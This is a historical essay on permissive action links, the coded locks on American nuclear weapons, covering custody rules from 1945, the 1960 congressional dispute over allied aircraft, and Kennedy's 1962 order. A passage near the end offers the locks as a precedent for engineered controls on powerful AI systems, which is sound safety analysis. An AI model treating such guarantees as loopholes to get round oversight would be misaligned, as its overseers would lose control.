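# Permissive Action Links on Nuclear Weapons as a Precedent for Narrow Technical Guarantees

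## What a permissive action link is and what it guarantees

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop anyone who has a working weapon from using it without permission. American weapons laboratories developed the device around 1960, and in 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered it for U.S. nuclear weapons in Europe.

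At a NATO ally's air base, an American custodial unit keeps the American nuclear bomb that an allied pilot would drop in a war. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a weapon safety manual, NATO commanders send the allied unit authority for the mission, and American commanders separately send the custodial unit authority to hand over and release the weapon. The custodial unit transfers the bomb only when a valid order has come through both chains of command. If the pilot seized the bomb sooner, he could carry and drop it but not arm it, because the code needed to arm it comes from higher authority and would not yet have arrived.

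*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020), gives the standard American definition of a permissive action link (PAL). A PAL is a device "included in or attached to a nuclear weapon system" that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code or combination. It may include equipment and cabling outside the weapon. The foreword describes the handbook as unofficial and "neither authoritative nor directive", so the definition does not have the force of a regulation.

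The department classifies the PAL as a form of "use control", its term for all the devices and procedures that allow authorized use of a weapon and obstruct unauthorized use. Other coded systems do a similar job on the aircraft or missile that carries the weapon. Strategic bombers have a Code Enable System, and land-based intercontinental missiles have a Positive Enable System. Popular accounts tend to group these systems with PALs, which is harmless for many purposes, but they protect different hardware.

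### Three ways for a weapon to go off wrongly

If the truck carrying the bomb crashed and the fire sent a stray current into the firing system, the result would be an accidental detonation. If a thief, a unit of the host country's army or an American officer acting alone tried to set the bomb off, that would be unauthorized use. If the president ordered the bomb's use because of a false warning of attack, the launch would be authorized but mistaken.

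A measure against one of these risks may do nothing about the others, although people often group them together as "the risk of accidental nuclear war". *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates them in a similar way, with different sets of measures for doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental risk.

To guard against accidents, designers rely on barriers and switches that keep electrical energy away from the detonators. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order that binds the agency responsible for building American warheads, limits the chance of a nuclear detonation before the enabling signals arrive. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each credible accident.

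The main text of the same order gives no such figure for unauthorized use and refers designers to a classified attachment. A meaningful figure would be hard to produce anyway. Engineers can estimate how hot jet fuel burns and how much current a lightning strike carries, and they can test components against both. But a thief looks for an attack the designers overlooked, and tests can't establish how often thieves would find one.

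A PAL is meant to prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Separate safety devices keep a burning bomb from exploding. Because a PAL adds parts and wiring to the weapon, the Department of Defense requires designers to check that use-control features do not compromise safety.

The lock also does not guard against a mistaken order. When the president orders the bomb's use, the code goes out with or before the order, the crew enters it, and the lock opens as designed. The government's own standards do not cover a mistaken order either. *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), a Department of Defense directive, sets four standards. The first concerns accidents, the third inadvertent arming or launch, and the fourth physical security. The second forbids deliberate arming, launching or releasing, "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". A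 launch ordered on a false alarm falls under this exception, so it does not violate the standard.

The Department of Defense replaced that directive with *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* in December 2024. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, said in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the existing standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The department said it revised them because of the spread of digital technology in the weapon systems.

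### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

A lock helps meet the demand that a nuclear weapon never be used without authorization, but it makes it harder to ensure that the weapon always works when its use is ordered. If a headquarters loses the code, or an attack cuts the link to the unit that needs it, a crew may receive a genuine order and be unable to arm the bomb. A bomb with no lock does best on "always", while one with a permanently disconnected arming circuit would fully satisfy "never" but be useless as a weapon. Decisions about how many people should hold the code and how quickly it can reach a unit are attempts to strike a tolerable balance between the two demands.

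The United States still guards against both failures. The Department of Energy order *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) treats "denial of authorized use" as the counterpart of unauthorized use. The term means any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working when its use is authorized, which would include jamming the lock shut. The order defines use control as whatever ensures timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation.

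The lock also depends on the two-person rule, under which no one may handle a nuclear weapon or its controls alone. The Department of Defense requires at least two cleared people whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step. PALs can enforce the rule in hardware. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference on weapon design, arming requires two different codes, entered at the same time or close together.

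The Department of Defense's 2013 directive also barred anyone with access to Sigma 14 information from a two-person team that might gain access to a weapon. Sigma 14 is the government's category of secret information on weapons' vulnerability to deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways to bypass their protections. Two custodians who conspire defeat the two-person rule but still lack the code, which is a good reason to have both the rule and the lock.

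### The code and the order

The phrase "the nuclear codes" conflates enabling codes with authorization messages, and the difference is important to understanding what a PAL can do. An enabling code unlocks hardware, much like a key. An authorization message gives a crew evidence that an order to use the weapon is genuine.

Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, trace the sequence for American missiles. The president opens a laminated card known as the biscuit and uses it to answer a challenge from the duty officer in the Pentagon's command center. A correct answer establishes who is speaking, and unlocks nothing. The command center then transmits the chosen attack option to the launch crews, who open their safes and compare the codes inside with the ones they have just received. An unlock code for that option goes to the crews as well. For a limited strike, the code lets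 them fire the selected missiles at the selected targets and no others, even though the crews already hold the keys for the rest. (These unlock codes belong to the launch system and are not PAL codes in the strict sense, but the division of labor is the same.)

A crew with a genuine order cannot carry it out without the enabling code. If the crew has the code, it is physically able to fire even without an order, and only training, procedure and other crew members can prevent someone from doing so.

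Blair and colleagues argue that the latter situation could easily arise in a limited nuclear war. A president who expected to lose communications might release codes for follow-up strikes along with the first order, and the crews would still have them if the president then decided to stop. To restore the lock, the National Security Agency would have to issue new codes, and someone would have to carry them to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes at a missile base often takes a full day, and some submarines might need weeks to return to port. The scenario is untested because no one has fought such a war, but it could occur without any malfunction if a president used the system's flexibility in a foreseeable way.

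### The parts of a narrow guarantee

A narrow technical guarantee is an assurance, by engineering or proof, that one precisely stated event will not happen under stated assumptions. To judge one, we need to know which event it rules out, which opponents it covers, what the protected device includes, and who holds the key.

A PAL's guarantee rules out arming a weapon, or in some systems launching it, without the code. This is narrower than ruling out all misuse of a nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy counts theft of a nuclear explosive, as well as unauthorized detonation, as deliberate unauthorized use. A lock on the arming circuit does not prevent theft, so guards and fences have to. A thief who gives up on a nuclear explosion still has the fissile material.

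Even for this one event, the assurance is weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. The Department of Energy concedes that "prevent" implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed", and the Department of Defense's 2013 directive defined the word as minimizing the possibility of an event. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual said that PALs "delay" a deliberate unauthorized detonation. Delay is useful only if someone acts during it, so PALs should be paired with a force that can recover the weapon. The second tenet of American nuclear weapon security requires guards to regain control immediately if denial of access fails. The Energy Department's order sets a research goal of developing weapons whose unauthorized use would be impossible without remanufacture.

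The assumed opponents are people who may have the weapon but lack the code: a thief, an ally, a lone officer, or a military unit acting on its own. They differ in skill and in how long they can work undisturbed, so the same lock might delay one for a week and another for only an afternoon. The Energy Department's 2026 orders also consider an opponent who never comes near a finished bomb. They require protection against malicious parts, introduced through the supply chain, that could override or degrade use control no matter how strong the code is.

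The protected device consists of the lock, the arming circuits behind it and whatever shields them from tampering. It does not include the radio links, the safes, the officers who keep the codes or the deliberations in the White House. The protection is also limited in time. According to Blair and colleagues, crews unlock the PALs on warheads for silo-based and submarine-launched missiles before fitting them to the missile, so the PAL covers only storage and transit. Once the missile is ready to fire, protection depends on other codes and procedures.

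In the United States, the Department of Defense's 2013 directive named the president as the sole authority for the employment of nuclear weapons. Military custodians, not the president, hold the codes for individual weapons. The guarantee therefore depends on the custodians releasing codes only on the president's order, and it no longer holds for any weapon whose code has already been released.

A permissive action link enforces a policy about who may use a nuclear weapon, but people have to choose that policy, including whether the president should hold the authority. The same lock would work equally well in a country where a single general controls the codes and in one where a cabinet must agree before any code is released. The lock checks whether the code entered is correct, and the correct code is the same whether someone enters it after a week of debate or in a panic.

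Some AI researchers are interested in PALs because they want a comparable lock for AI, an engineered or proven assurance that a powerful system cannot do some specified dangerous thing without permission. The PAL is an attractive precedent because governments have built it and lived with it for decades, under conditions where failure could have been catastrophic. But a PAL does not restrain its legitimate principal, the person or body whose orders the control system exists to carry out, and much of the danger from nuclear weapons comes from what that principal might order. This raises the question of how much a guarantee with that limit is worth.

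## Guards and custody rules before coded locks, 1945–1960

Before the first coded locks, the United States controlled its nuclear weapons largely by deciding who held which parts. This was easy with early bombs because the capsule of fissile material was separate from the casing, explosives and wiring. According to Elliott's *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005), the bomber's crew inserted the capsule on the way to the target and removed it before landing if the mission was called off. Without the capsule, only the conventional explosives could go off, so a thief who took the bomb alone would not have a nuclear weapon.

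### Civilian custody and separate cores

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of both pieces to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. The armed services wanted them back almost at once. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes the dispute in detail. In May 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, speaking for the services, argued that the weapons had to be quickly available under a single military command, and that the men who would use them in battle needed experience handling and repairing them. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. President Harry Truman sided with the civilians that July, calling custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

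Nichols and Bradbury argued about readiness and technical competence, not theft or mutiny. Their arguments were part of a larger debate about civilian control of the armed forces.

Civilian custody was also weaker in practice than the law suggests. By 1950 the storage site known as Baker had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who did the guarding and much of the inspection and maintenance. In 1951 at least one commissioner considered the commission's custody "an empty concept".

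Keeping bombs far from their fissile capsules was a real barrier to unauthorized use. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military store bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The capsules stayed in the United States until the president agreed to send them. An officer in England who wanted to start a nuclear war on his own would have had no fissile material. In one respect this was better than a lock, which he might have been able to pick or bypass.

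Keeping capsules apart from bombs also made the weapons slower to ready. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that poor communications, transport problems and enemy action would delay joining the two in the first days of a war. They said American troops abroad could protect complete weapons, and that the risk was no greater than the country already took with its other forces there. Presidents gradually accepted this argument. Capsules went to Guam in 1951. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower approved more for ships and for bases that the United States fully controlled, and in 1954 the military received authority to keep complete weapons in Britain and West Germany.

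In 1955 Eisenhower tried to keep civilians in charge of the largest bombs, those above 600 kilotons, or roughly forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Their capsules of nuclear material had to stay in rooms that the Atomic Energy Commission controlled or with one of its custodians, and nobody could insert a capsule unless the custodian was present and approved. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, objected that a bomber evacuating its base with an incomplete weapon would have to land again before it could attack.

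The civilians' role then shrank quickly. In 1956 Eisenhower approved an automatic transfer of all finished weapons to the military whenever certain senior commanders declared a defense emergency. He also gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in air defense. From February 1957 military officers acted as the commission's custodians for the large bombs at all dispersed sites. Two years later Eisenhower gave the Defense Department custody of every weapon outside the central reserve. By then the stockpile had grown from about 13 bombs in 1947 to more than 12,000.

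### Sealed weapons and the lone airman

While custody was passing to the military, designers were eliminating the separate core. Elliott dates the change to 1957, when the United States began producing sealed weapons with the fissile material already inside. Crews no longer had to insert the core and could load a sealed weapon onto an aircraft ready for use. But custodians could no longer store the core in a different building or on a different continent from the rest of the weapon.

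Some sealed weapons could not detonate without a removable arming plug. A custodian could keep the plug instead, which restored part of the old barrier. But a plug was presumably much easier to replace than a plutonium core, and fitting it took time that forces on high alert did not have. Sealed weapons also troubled safety engineers, because a severe accident could set one off. William Stevens, a former official of Sandia National Laboratories, describes years of work on this danger in a history released by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records.

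Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, examined both accidents with nuclear weapons and their misuse in an October 1958 study. He later recalled, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that a single person, perhaps an airman, sometimes had access to a weapon, and that "one man alone could have triggered an unauthorized nuclear detonation". That person would have needed only access and some knowledge of the weapon, not a theft, a foreign conspirator or an order from a rogue general.

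Iklé recommended locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of environmental sensors, according to *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, Wellerstein and Kelly's (2018) catalogue entry for the study, which government reviewers sanitized before release. An environmental sensor keeps a weapon from arming until it detects the physical conditions of a real mission. Elliott gives the example of the Genie, a nuclear air-to-air missile that had to accelerate and then decelerate before it could arm. Such a sensor would thwart an airman tampering with a warhead in a storage bunker, but it would do little against a pilot who took off without orders and attacked a target. Stopping the pilot would require a lock, because his flight would produce the same conditions as a real mission.

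Accounts differ on whether early weapons had locks. Iklé remembered no locks before 1957, while Elliott says that most early weapons had mechanical combination locks. By his account, these locks allowed unlimited attempts, so a patient thief could have opened one by trying every combination.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

In December 1957 the NATO heads of government agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. The host country would build the storage sites and protect them from outside attack, while an American detachment held the weapons.

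American officials defined custody as control over a weapon tight enough that "it would take an act of force" to obtain it without authorization. Read literally, this is a low bar. An armed sentry beside an aircraft meets it because a pilot would have to defy him to leave, even if the sentry could not stop the pilot.

The Americans' actual control over a weapon depended on how fast it had to be ready. For slower systems, such as the Honest John rocket and the eight-inch howitzer, the custodian kept the capsule or arming plug until an order to fire arrived. With the Nike Hercules, an air defense missile that sometimes had to sit ready on its launcher, the Americans kept the arming plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. They removed nothing from the Thor and Jupiter missiles once the warheads were on, and relied instead on an agreement with the host government and on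 an American officer's control of the launch.

American custody was hardest to maintain on fighter-bombers. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, decided to put allied strike aircraft on quick reaction alert. For the allies he considered capable, two aircraft in each squadron would stand ready to go within fifteen minutes, and a complete American weapon could already be on board. The rules still required an American custodian to control the weapon until Norstad released it, but on the runway that control could depend on a single armed soldier.

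Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, saw this arrangement in late 1960 while traveling with members of Congress. In the best-known version of his story, he asked a young American sentry at a German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Gizmodo quotes him as saying "shoot at those things and don't worry about it". The advice has some logic, since another pilot could still use the bomb if the first were shot, but bullets may make the bomb unusable.

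The evidence for the conversation is thin. It rests on what Agnew remembered years later, as the National Security Archive acknowledges in a passage that Gizmodo quotes. Retellings also disagree about details, including Agnew's job. The Archive describes him as a senior staffer at Los Alamos, but The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* (2017) says he was at the time science adviser to NATO's supreme commander.

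The setting is much better documented than the sentry's answer. The Pentagon's history records the alert aircraft, the congressional tour and the complaints that followed. Five years later, in November 1965, the newspaper story *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads* described the same practice, with American atomic weapons on German F-104 fighters on quick reaction alert. We can therefore treat the sentry's answer as an anecdote and still accept that sentries stood in his position.

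### Congress asks who has the weapon

Agnew accompanied members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of nine senators and nine representatives that oversaw the nuclear program. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Defense Department to keep the committee fully informed. Section 92 of the act also barred anyone else, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon.

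At a closed hearing on February 2, 1960, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed officials on whether an ally took possession of an American bomb when it was loaded onto the ally's aircraft. Ramey recounts in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that a New York newspaper ran a well-informed story on the dispute the next morning, Eisenhower discussed the subject later that morning, and Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, issued a statement that afternoon. Anderson reminded the administration that its own witnesses had promised in 1958 to keep complete weapons in American custody.

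The politicians disagreed about when American custody ended. Representative Chet Holifield could accept that a bomb on a parked aircraft was still in American custody, much as if a soldier were guarding it in a bunker, but he thought custody ended at takeoff. Anderson thought exclusive American custody ended when the bomb was loaded onto the aircraft, because custody then became joint. The State and Defense departments maintained that the arrangements on the ground were lawful and that the president could let the aircraft take off when an attack was imminent.

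State Department officials also worried about custody. In a National Security Archive briefing book reprinted by OpEdNews, one official, Farley, points to the Genie and another weapon, Lulu, both of which had to leave the ground, and therefore American custody, when hostilities were near. He also wanted a colleague to assure Norstad that the department's interest did not imply doubt about the general's competence. When the department sent a man to inspect typical sites, he got no farther than Paris because Norstad objected.

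Holifield's subcommittee reached the bases in the fall of 1960, and its report went to the incoming Kennedy administration early the next year. The committee expressed "serious doubt" that American custodians' limited control over weapons on alert was consistent with section 92, though the executive branch read the statute differently. The committee had a stronger case that the alert broke the 1958 assurances, since defense officials had testified that they would keep nuclear components apart from aircraft and missiles. It also complained that it should have been told of Norstad's decision promptly, not after the procedures took effect in July. The committee argued that if the government wanted to share control with allies, it should ask Congress to change the law.

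### Allies, rogue officers and the case against locks

The committee also recommended a permissive action link on all weapons in NATO Europe. The choice of Europe is good evidence that it worried mainly about an ally using the weapons. If it had mainly feared a rogue American officer, it would have had at least as much reason to start with Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers. Elliott also concludes that preventing use by an ally was the first motive for PALs.

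Some Americans did fear their own commanders. General Thomas Power took over Strategic Air Command in 1957, and a general who had reported to him later said, "I used to worry that General Power was not stable." The subordinate feared that Power could, under certain conditions, have launched the force himself. Richard Rhodes printed the remark in *Dark Sun* in 1995, decades after the events, and it is only one man's opinion of his superior. It shows that the worry existed inside the Air Force, but not that it had much to do with the committee's demand. A lock on a bomb in Germany would not have restrained Power's bombers.

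The Joint Chiefs saw no need for a new device. They judged custody, control and security satisfactory, according to a paper summarized in the OpEdNews reprint. The reprint also quotes a description of the paper as expressing suspicion of anything that might "circumvent the established chain of command". The readiness argument they had made against civilian custodians also applied to locks, because a late code could be as bad as a missing capsule for forces on fifteen-minute alert.

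Their case deserves some weight, because no unauthorized detonation had occurred and the military did keep an essential part away from the weapon where it thought the delay was acceptable. The Defense Department's policy was to do so unless it would mean a "gross violation of the principle of military readiness". But this exception applied to the weapons that most needed a barrier. A bomb on an allied aircraft at the end of a runway was complete and minutes from takeoff, so the readiness rule left it with the least physical protection. A lock would allow the bomb to stay on the aircraft while the means of arming it stayed elsewhere.

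Stern, a State Department official, believed that mechanical interlocks would safeguard custody and control. His colleague Pender was less sure. He pointed out that a lock could not stop someone from seizing a weapon, so it might not settle the legal dispute with the committee, though it would probably remove the main motive for seizing one. The law concerned possession of the bomb, and a lock affects only its use. Agnew thought use was the more urgent problem, and early in 1961 he proposed a coded switch inside the weapon, the idea behind the locks that Kennedy ordered the following year.

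## Kennedy's decision to lock weapons in Europe, 1961–1964

The coded switch that Harold Agnew proposed in early 1961 grew out of the congressional tour of NATO bases a few months earlier. At the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962) with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Representative Chet Holifield recalled that Agnew had suggested an electronic device under American control to protect against seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt". A member of the Atomic Energy Commission was traveling with the party, and the weapons laboratories began work soon after the party returned.

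Sandia built an electromechanical prototype, and Agnew brought an early version to a closed hearing of the committee. Two custodians, neither of whom knew the whole four-digit code, would connect a decoder to the weapon by cable and turn its knobs to enter the code.

The device was first called a "prescribed action link", or in some accounts "proscribed". Surviving papers suggest that the change to "permissive" was less orderly than the usual story, in which officers disliked the hint of prohibition and the name changed after hearings in the spring of 1961. Marvin Stern, a research official at the Defense Department, was already talking about a permissive link that February, before the hearings, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*. Holifield was still using "Prescribed Action Link" in September 1962, and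 *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) still used it four decades later.

Stern also said that the device had grown out of concern about command and control within the United States, and that the same principles could apply in Europe. His account suggests that distrust of allies was not the only reason Americans wanted locks.

### Berlin and the front line

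In August 1961, soon after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, President Kennedy asked Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara for urgent measures to strengthen control over nuclear weapons in Europe. General Earle Partridge's task force on command and control took up the question, and an October memorandum to Kennedy, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, summarized its preliminary conclusions. The task force thought the existing safeguards would keep weapons meant for American forces out of unfriendly hands. It wanted stricter custody of weapons meant for allies, and it urged the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to give the permissive link priority.

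Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had reviewed NATO policy for Kennedy, argued more broadly that without effective safeguards the United States might be unable to stop a conventional battle from escalating automatically into a nuclear one. General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, similarly worried that front-line units might fire their nuclear weapons to avoid losing them to an advancing enemy. This could happen even if everyone in the unit was loyal and sane. Holding the unlock code farther from the front would take the decision away from the people under the most pressure to fire.

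### More warheads and the promise of locks

Kennedy also had to decide whether to send more warheads. The United States had placed about 500 in Europe for allied forces by the time he took office, and it sent few more over the next fifteen months while officials studied custody and control. In April 1962 the Pentagon asked to send roughly 1,000 more, including 480 for air defense, 420 for the battlefield and 125 for strike aircraft.

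Kennedy agreed, with conditions. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, explained them to Holifield and senior members of his committee on May 1 (*White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, 1962). The government would give top priority to putting permissive links on the Jupiters, ballistic missiles based in Italy and Turkey, and then on other weapons. It would send no bombs for Turkish strike aircraft, and it would keep two-stage weapons, generally the most powerful kind, off any aircraft on quick reaction alert.

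When Holifield asked about the locks, Gilpatric told him the warheads would go to Europe before the locks were installed. Officials at the briefing also preferred to say little in public about custody of the bombs on alert aircraft until the locks had made that custody "more effective", which in effect conceded part of the committee's case. Senator Henry Jackson accepted that the United States was stuck with supplying warheads for surface-to-surface weapons, but he objected to arming allied strike aircraft with nuclear weapons, which he regarded as proliferation.

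The link between locks and dispersal helps explain why the armed services came to accept a device that the Joint Chiefs had at first thought unnecessary. Without a lock, commanders could keep tight control only by withholding a part or by concentrating weapons under a strong American guard at a few well-known sites, which Soviet forces could destroy or capture. The lock let commanders spread the weapons among more bases in a period of tension and still decide who used them, because the code did not have to travel with the bomb.

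The Joint Chiefs accepted the locks grudgingly. Lemnitzer told the committee in September 1962 that they were useful in certain areas, chiefly in stopping other nationals from misusing a weapon. He worried that a device "hurried through" development could in effect disarm American forces. If a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters, the troops under its command might hold weapons they could not fire. By then the Chiefs had accepted that locks had some use and were arguing over how many weapons should have them and how soon.

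### What Wiesner thought a lock could do

On May 29, 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four objectives that a permissive link might serve, each technically harder to achieve than the one before. His memo accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

The easiest objective was to stop a lone disturbed person, whom Wiesner called "an individual psychotic". Fred Iklé had worried about a lone airman of this kind in 1958. Wiesner thought existing measures had already met this objective at least in part, and that the available lock would add "probably decisive" protection.

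Wiesner left the legal and political requirements of American control outside his review, and the dispute with Congress over them continued. Holifield was still complaining that September about a "fiction of possession" on alert aircraft.

A harder objective was to prevent American or allied troops from using their weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat. Wiesner said only that the lock "would certainly deter" them, not that it would stop them. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, had visited the laboratories earlier in the year. He reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that Sandia's simple combination lock for the Jupiters would delay an intruder by two to four hours if he knew how to take the warhead apart. That delay is ample protection against a pilot who decides to take off, since he can't dismantle a bomb in flight, but much less against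 a unit with technicians, a workshop and control of the base.

The hardest objective was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought designers could not fully achieve this until they found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The Livermore laboratory was working on a more sophisticated system meant to guard against seizure by an ally, theft and sabotage. But Taylor expected it to take several years to perfect, and engineers could not add it to existing weapons.

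The locks available in 1962 were therefore weakest against the threat that had created most of the demand for them. Holifield's committee feared a mutinous colonel or an unstable allied government. A government that held the warhead and had its own engineers would probably have defeated the first locks eventually. Against such a government, the locks mainly gave the United States a few hours to negotiate, send troops or destroy the weapon.

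Wiesner openly said that he had based his recommendations on the best equipment available, rather than choosing an objective and working out what equipment it required. He had then asked how much that equipment would help and how quickly the Atomic Energy Commission could install it. Taylor had found the laboratories working in much the same way. Their scientists were setting their own objectives because nobody had told them which weapons to protect, how well the locks had to perform or who would hold the code.

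The commission proposed an electromechanical lock with a preset numerical code for most aircraft bombs and for the warheads of longer-range missiles. It proposed mechanical combination locks as a stopgap for short-range missiles and for bombs that could not easily take the electromechanical lock. Custodians would keep the arming plugs for these weapons, and for the eight-inch artillery shell, in safes that could destroy their contents.

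The program included no specific equipment for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire. Wiesner called it a particularly difficult case because of its size and because troops might carry it far forward. It was also the clearest example of the front-line problem that worried Norstad, so the argument for locking it was among the strongest.

### Five programs and Kennedy's choice

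Wiesner then described five possible programs, beginning with the allied weapons that could be used most quickly and ending with almost every American nuclear weapon in or around Europe. The White House papers give these estimates:

| Program | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost | Cost in fiscal 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
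| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including those for British systems in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| 4 | Program 3, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
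| 5 | Program 4, plus American weapons based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth program on June 6, 1962. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, he committed the government to buying devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He told McNamara to submit an installation schedule after consulting the State Department about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allied forces. He also ordered urgent research on more capable locks.

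The third program covered every weapon that the United States held for an ally, at $10.2 million, and would have been enough if Kennedy had wanted only to restrain allies. He chose to spend another $13.2 million, more than half the total, on locking weapons held for American forces. The memorandum does not give his reason. He may have wanted to prevent unauthorized use by his own troops, which was one of Wiesner's objectives.

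Another explanation is diplomatic. Holifield said White House, Pentagon and State Department officials had been telling his committee that American nuclear plans should follow a principle of uniformity. They had already removed two-stage weapons from American alert aircraft after deciding not to give them to allied ones. Locking everyone's bombs could pass for ordinary good practice, whereas locking only the German ones would have shown the Germans that the Americans distrusted them. Both motives probably played a part.

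Holifield rejected the argument for uniformity. He told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated", and he objected especially to locks on weapons aboard American ships, where no foreigner could reach them. He also thought the government should gain operating experience before putting locks on every type of weapon. By September 1962 the committee, which had done more than anyone to start the program, was siding with the Joint Chiefs against the broadest version.

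### Who would hold the code

Wiesner wrote that the combinations to the locks "could be held at any echelon of command". If necessary, the American custodial officer beside the weapon could hold them, and the weapon would be as ready for use as it had been without a lock. Wiesner meant this to reassure people who feared that a lock would slow them down. But he acknowledged that giving the combination to the custodian in the field would also restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today", when the program was meant to improve that control.

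If a distant headquarters keeps the code for a bomb on a German airfield, the lock restrains the pilot, the American custodian and both of their commanders. If the custodian holds the code, the lock still stops a pilot who takes off without permission, but not the custodian himself. It also offers little protection if host-country soldiers capture him and force him to reveal the code.

The October 1961 memorandum to Kennedy was written on the assumption that custodians would receive the combination only when someone authorized firing. National Security Action Memorandum 160 specifies which weapons should have locks and who should pay for them, but not who should hold the codes or when custodians should receive them. Kennedy could therefore order a lock for every weapon in Europe without settling how much control the locks would give him.

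Poor communications in Europe were a practical reason to keep the code close to the weapon. Holifield's committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. The Partridge task force feared that an attack might destroy nuclear weapons before anyone could authorize their use. By September 1962 the American command in Europe had orders to send unannounced practice release messages down to the weapon sites and to report what went wrong, according to *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer, 1962).

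Wiesner answered the worry about communications by arguing that any real system of control needs a way to send troops an order to fire, and that a headquarters able to send the order can also send the combination. If its communications fail, the troops should not be firing anyway.

This reply is good as long as troops have to wait for an order. It is less convincing when a commander has permission in advance, as Eisenhower had given for air defense. He needs no new order, but he still needs the code. If headquarters wanted him to be able to act after losing contact, it would have to send the code early, probably during a crisis. The lock would then stop protecting the weapon just when unauthorized use had become more likely.

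### The September 1962 date and the Jupiters

A common claim is that the government finished installing the locks in September 1962 for $23 million. The cost is close to Wiesner's estimate for the program Kennedy chose, but the date is almost two years earlier than Wiesner expected, even for what he called a crash program.

Other records from that September also contradict the claim. On September 18 Holifield described the $23.3 million as money the administration had requested. Two days later Lemnitzer sent the White House the text of a briefing on the program's status. The Joint Chiefs had submitted a schedule for "possible installation" on August 11, and McNamara had not yet passed his recommendations on to Kennedy. Installation was apparently due to begin in October. Sandia was still producing new designs, including one it had developed in six weeks after two of its technicians helped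 survey NATO's weapons.

Work on the locks continued well after September 1962. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* dates from March 1963. According to an online *Document Library* of records on nuclear command, the deputy secretary of defense was still writing to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, in July 1964 about modified installation of the devices on various weapons. The claim about September 1962 is therefore wrong, although a few locks may have reached Europe by that fall.

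The Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no locks when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, although they had been the top priority for locks all year. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had told Holifield's committee in May that work on the Jupiters could start late that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following fall. During the crisis, Turkey held the missiles, while Americans had custody of the warheads. If the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might attack the Jupiters in return, and someone at the sites might fire back without asking Washington.

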